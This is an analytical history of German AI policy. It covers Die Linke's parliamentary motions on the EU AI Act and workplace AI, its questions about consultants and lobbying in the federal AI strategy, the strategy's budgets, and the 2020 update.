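In 2019, Kemmer taunted Die Linke for having no motion of its own. In the summer of 2023, the party introduced one on the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Sitte was the motion's first signatory, and Kemmer was the CDU/CSU's rapporteur for it.

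The motion would have committed the government to certain positions in the Brussels negotiations. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), Die Linke wanted a public authority to check high-risk systems before they reached the market. It wanted the same strict rules for all foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. It also called for a ban without exceptions on emotion recognition and on biometric identification in public spaces.

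The party applied Sitte's 2019 argument to Europe. It concluded from the government's reports and answers that Germany was representing the single market very well in Brussels, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well. Work was a small part of this argument. The committee's report contains only one demand about working life, for more investment in further training, which the SPD and the Greens, both in government by then, supported.

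They still rejected the motion on 8 November 2023, as did every other group. The FDP called it the epitome of hostility to technology and warned that nobody would develop AI models in Europe if all foundation models counted as high-risk. The Greens also opposed classifying them all that way. The CDU/CSU had a good objection to the ban on emotion recognition, citing a health project in southern Germany that used the technology with autistic children.

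Tatti had left Die Linke a few weeks before that vote to join Sahra Wagenknecht's new party. Sitte was no longer in parliament when their former group returned to the subject of work in a motion of 17 March 2026. Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* that many companies were cutting jobs as AI supported or replaced more and more tasks, that artists and writers were losing commissions to AI, and that employers increasingly used it to monitor people at work.

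They added a group of workers whom Tatti had not mentioned, the people who sort and label training data for AI companies. The companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries, where it is badly paid and can be distressing when the material is violent or abusive. The motion would have made AI providers liable for decent pay and working conditions along this supply chain.

The toughest demand from Lemke and colleagues was an EU ban on AI that allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal characteristics, or that monitors and rates their performance. The AI Act already classes such systems as high-risk, so employers may use them under conditions. A ban would have dealt with the kind of surveillance for which Tatti had criticised Amazon. It would also have stopped works councils from agreeing to a system that their colleagues found useful. Read strictly, it might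 even have banned software that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep.

The motion is less convincing on the economics. Its sponsors doubted the promised productivity gains but also held that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. Both can be true if firms cut jobs because they believe the promises, or accept worse results to save money, but the sponsors did not argue this.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records that on 10 June 2026 the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted in committee to recommend that the Bundestag reject the motion. The Greens, now in opposition, voted for it with Die Linke, although they thought it focused heavily on the risks. The SPD argued that a bill already before parliament met the motion's main aims and that developments in Europe had made the motion out of date.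 The AfD said the motion would hold back competition, innovation and efficiency. Die Linke wanted to stop the "AI omnibus", a proposal to loosen the AI Act, but the CDU/CSU thanked the government for its efforts on it in Brussels. None of the recorded replies mentions workplace surveillance or the people who label data. The economic affairs and culture committees also gave their opinions on the motion, but the Bundestag had not referred it to the labour committee.

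## Who shaped the strategy, where did the money go, and what did the 2020 update change?

Three ministries wrote the AI strategy with some help from the consultancy Roland Berger, and ministers discussed AI with several companies while officials were drafting and implementing it. Sitte asked the government about these contacts several times in 2018 and 2019. Its answers don't suggest that lobbyists wrote any of the measures, but they had gaps, and the government later disclosed a meeting with a start-up that it had not mentioned to her. The early budgets were mostly for research, technology and security, with smaller sums for work and society. In the 2020 update, the government raised its promised funding from €3 billion to €5 billion and gave more weight to the pandemic, the environment and Europe.

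### What did Roland Berger do?

In October 2018, Sitte asked the federal government how many people from Roland Berger were working on the strategy, what they were doing and what they cost. The government referred her to its answer to one of her earlier written questions. It added that it had hired no other private contractors, and left open whether consultants would later help carry out or evaluate the strategy.

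The firm was therefore certainly involved, but it is unclear how much it influenced the text. A consultancy might organise workshops and sort comments, or it might suggest what the state should pay for, which would matter much more to Sitte's argument. Die Linke did not claim that Roland Berger had suggested what to fund, and wrote in its later questions only that the government had involved the firm as an external consultancy.

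In September 2019 the federal government told Sitte that no representatives of companies, associations or societies had taken part when the ministries agreed on the strategy among themselves (Bundesregierung, 2019). This is hard to reconcile with Roland Berger's role, but the firm may have worked on the draft without joining the talks between ministries, or the government may not have counted a paid adviser as a company representative.

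### Contacts with companies and lobbyists

In *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, Sitte, Achelwilm and colleagues (2019) thought it important for the government to hear outside views and did not object to lobbying as such, as long as different groups got an equal hearing. They also expected the government to disclose, without being asked, which outsiders had influenced its plans for carrying out the strategy and whether the people involved were suitably diverse.

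In its figures on diversity, the federal government reported that 24 men and two women ran the centres for AI research. It counted 154 men and 47 women in the leadership and working groups of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, the research ministry's network of AI experts. The labour ministry's group on AI at work was somewhat more balanced, with 25 men and 14 women.

The government disclosed less about outsiders working inside the ministries. It said that three people on secondment had dealt with the strategy and that the ministries had fully reimbursed their employers, but it did not name them. It said the employers mostly followed public-sector pay scales voluntarily, which suggests they were research institutes or similar bodies rather than private companies.

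It also listed the six specialist forums that had advised on the draft. The forums, which the ministries held between 12 and 21 September 2018, covered health and care, research, transfer to business, work, mobility, and industrial production. The forum on work is evidence against the idea that the government consulted only business.

Sitte's group then sent longer lists of questions to individual ministries. It asked for every agreed contact with outsiders, the outsiders' proposals and any wording the ministry had adopted. The Bundesregierung answered with a separate paper for each ministry, all titled *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (2019).

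The research ministry replied that it had no duty to record all its contacts and could not do so efficiently. It also declined to name everyone below the leadership, citing their right to control their personal data. Not logging every phone call is reasonable, but Sitte's group had also asked which written proposals had come in, and the ministry said it could not reconstruct this either. It had no central record and saw no need to publish such papers unless they concerned a draft law. It pointed out that the government had published every response to the 2018 online consultation.

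For the first half of 2019, the ministry listed a few leadership-level conversations. Research Minister Anja Karliczek met the metalworkers' union IG Metall in March, and her state secretary spoke to Bosch in April and to Bitkom in May. The ministry said these talks covered general questions, such as the needs of business, science and society, and that it had worked out the details of the measures without outsiders.

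The ministry's list of outside events leans more towards business. Between May 2018 and September 2019, its leaders attended at least 16 events on AI, and businesses or their associations hosted at least six of them. The hosts included the Federation of German Industries, the electrical industry's association and Fujitsu. None of the 16 was clearly a union event. However, leaders who spoke at a trade congress did not necessarily take instructions there, and the unions may have held fewer events on AI.

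Die Linke also asked whether the ministry had involved critical organisations such as the Chaos Computer Club, AI Now and AlgorithmWatch. Of the three, only AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, had taken part in the specialist forums.

The government's answers about the health ministry were similar. It listed two conversations between Health Minister Jens Spahn and start-ups in early 2019, without naming the firms. It said the ministry had awarded no contracts for carrying out the strategy, though VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, a company that manages funding programmes for the ministry, had given editorial and administrative help with a call for proposals. The company did this under an existing arrangement and apparently not as a lobbyist.

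The defence ministry replied that it had nothing to carry out under the strategy. But the federal government listed conferences on AI and security that generals had attended, including one that Microsoft's German subsidiary had co-hosted.

### The meeting that Sitte did not hear about

The transport ministry's short answer contains the clearest example of companies contributing to AI policy. The federal government disclosed that Transport Minister Andreas Scheuer had invited experts to a talk on 26 September 2018, while the strategy was still in preparation. Attendees came from BMW, Bosch, Deutsche Bahn, Deutsche Telekom, the freight company Cargonexx, a start-up called Augustus Intelligence, and several research institutions.

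Augustus Intelligence became widely known in June 2020, when *Der Spiegel* reported that Philipp Amthor, a CDU member of the Bundestag, had lobbied for it. The FDP then asked about the company's meetings at the transport ministry. The federal government acknowledged in *Termine von Augustus Intelligence im BMVI* (2020) that the founders had also met Scheuer on 9 July 2018, partly to prepare for the September talk. It said nobody had recommended the meeting to the ministry, and that it had invited the firm for its expertise and to hear from a start-up as well as large companies.

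Sitte's group had asked for a list of all the ministry's meetings with company representatives about the AI strategy since the 2017 election. A meeting to prepare the September talk seems to fall under that request, yet the ministry did not mention it in 2019. The ministry had warned that it kept no complete record, so the omission may have been an oversight, but it still shows that Die Linke could not rely on the lists it received.

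The FDP also learned that seven of the ten experts at the September talk worked for companies and three for research institutions. None represented passengers, consumers or employees. They discussed uses of AI in transport, the transfer of research into practice, computing capacity, access to data, and competitiveness with the United States and Asia. The federal government confirmed that what it learned from the talk went into the ministry's action plan for AI in mobility, the ministry's main contribution to the strategy.

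This supports part of Sitte's complaint. A minister took advice on AI mainly from companies, competition was on the agenda, and the results influenced policy. But the government also heard from others on the subject, at a broader forum on mobility that the ministries had held six days earlier.

### Facebook's institute in Munich

In early 2019, the Technical University of Munich announced an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, with €6.5 million from Facebook over five years. Nicole Gohlke of Die Linke, with Sitte as second signatory, asked whether a company with Facebook's record on data protection was a suitable partner for research on AI ethics. They mentioned the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a British firm had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

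In *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), the German government declined to judge the institute's agreement with Facebook. It said that universities decide for themselves whether to accept private money, under the law of their federal state, and must take their own precautions to protect academic freedom. The government had not taken part in the talks and had no information about the agreement or the institute's aims.

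The government was right that responsibility lay with the Länder, which run the universities. But its claim that private funding does not call the independence of research into question is too sweeping. Company money need not corrupt research, but it can influence which questions researchers ask, and the risk is greater when they study the ethics of the donor's own products. Whether that happened in Munich would depend on the terms of the agreement, which the government did not know.

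Gohlke and Sitte also asked whether professorships at the institute would count towards the 100 new ones in the AI strategy. The government said only that it would look at its own goals. It also had no systematic overview of company-funded AI research at universities. This gap is more serious, because a government that wants to build up AI research with public money should know roughly how much of that research companies already fund.

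### Where the money went

Sitte and her party asked which ministry was paying which body and whether anyone else was paying too, but said little about how much the state should spend on AI. The AfD was more interested in the total. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Verantwortung*, Cotar, Schulz and Espendiller were puzzled that the government expected contributions from business, science and the Länder to at least double its own investment.

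The Bundesregierung answered in September 2019 with a long list of budgets. The largest ones, and those most relevant to Die Linke's concerns, were:

| Body or programme | Purpose | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency | Research for internal and external security, with AI as one possible topic | €50 million for 2019, €355 million planned for 2020–2023 |
| Agency for breakthrough innovations | New technologies, with AI as a central topic | €14 million for 2019, about €100 million planned for 2020–2021 |
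| Centres for AI research, including the DFKI | Research on machine learning and big data | About €90 million since 2014 |
| Regional centres for research on work | Effects of new technology on work, starting with AI | Up to €75 million until 2025 |
| AI projects in aviation | Production, data analysis and safety | Almost €70 million from the end of 2019 |
| AI Observatory | Effects of AI, above all on work | €6.5 million a year, 2019–2022 |
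| Workplace trials | New ways of working, partly with AI | €9 million for 2019, about €15 million for 2020–2022 |
| Advice on AI for smaller firms | AI trainers and related services | €5 million for 2019, €14 million for later years |
| Fund for digital work and society | AI expertise and projects for the common good | €1.3 million for 2019, €5.5 million a year for 2020–2022 |

These are budgets and plans, so they do not show how much the ministries spent. Some of the money would have come even without the AI strategy. Neither of the two agencies existed yet, and both were meant to have much wider tasks.

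The four programmes on work and society (the research centres on work, the observatory, the workplace trials and the fund) add up to about €143 million, or just under 5 per cent of the €3 billion promised. That figure overstates spending on AI, because only one of the 17 workplace projects that began in November 2018 tested it. But it leaves out the "Centres for the Future" that the labour ministry was still planning, and the research ministry's funding for work on explainable AI and human-machine cooperation, which also serves social aims. The true share was probably higher than 5 per cent, but it would have to be several times higher to bring work and society close to equal rank with competitiveness.

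The large research budgets were elsewhere, but the labour ministry was building up staff to work on AI. It had used new posts for the digitalisation of work to create 13 positions in a new department, though these covered more than AI. The research ministry had created two posts for the strategy, and the economics ministry had created none specifically for it.

### The 2020 update

The cabinet adopted the update on 2 December 2020, months later than planned. The coalition had already added €2 billion for AI in its pandemic stimulus package of June 2020, bringing the total to €5 billion up to 2025. The extra money therefore came from a programme to revive the economy, not from a new decision about the purpose of AI.

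In the update, the government emphasized fighting pandemics, sustainability (especially the environment and climate), and European and international cooperation. It also merged the twelve fields of action into five: skilled people, research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. These changes addressed the Greens' criticisms on the environment and Europe better than they did Sitte's call for a public discussion of aims.

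The new structure was a mixed result for Die Linke. Society became one of five main fields, but work no longer appeared in any of the titles. In 2018, two of the twelve fields had covered work, counting training. Titles are weak evidence of a government's priorities, however. The ministries kept the AI Observatory, and parliament strengthened works councils' rights the following year.

Unlike in 2018, the government waited for the Enquete Commission to finish. But the commission's final report came only about five weeks before the cabinet adopted the update, which left three ministries little time to work through it and change their plans.

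The Bundestag debated the update on 16 April 2021, together with a research programme on microelectronics. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 222. Sitzung* (2021), Karliczek opened the debate and took an intervention from Diether Dehm of Die Linke. Sitte gave her party's only speech, which fills less than a page of the record.

Die Linke again had no motion on the agenda, and neither did the Greens. The FDP had one on better conditions for the use of AI, and the AfD had two. In one, the AfD opposed any legal regulation of AI in recruitment, while the government was preparing to give works councils a clearer say over its use in hiring.

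The coalition lost power later that year, and the next government announced that it would develop the strategy further. In March 2024, members of the Bundestag were still asking the federal government which ministry was in charge of this work, how often the ministries had met about it, and how much money was left for new AI projects in 2024 and 2025.
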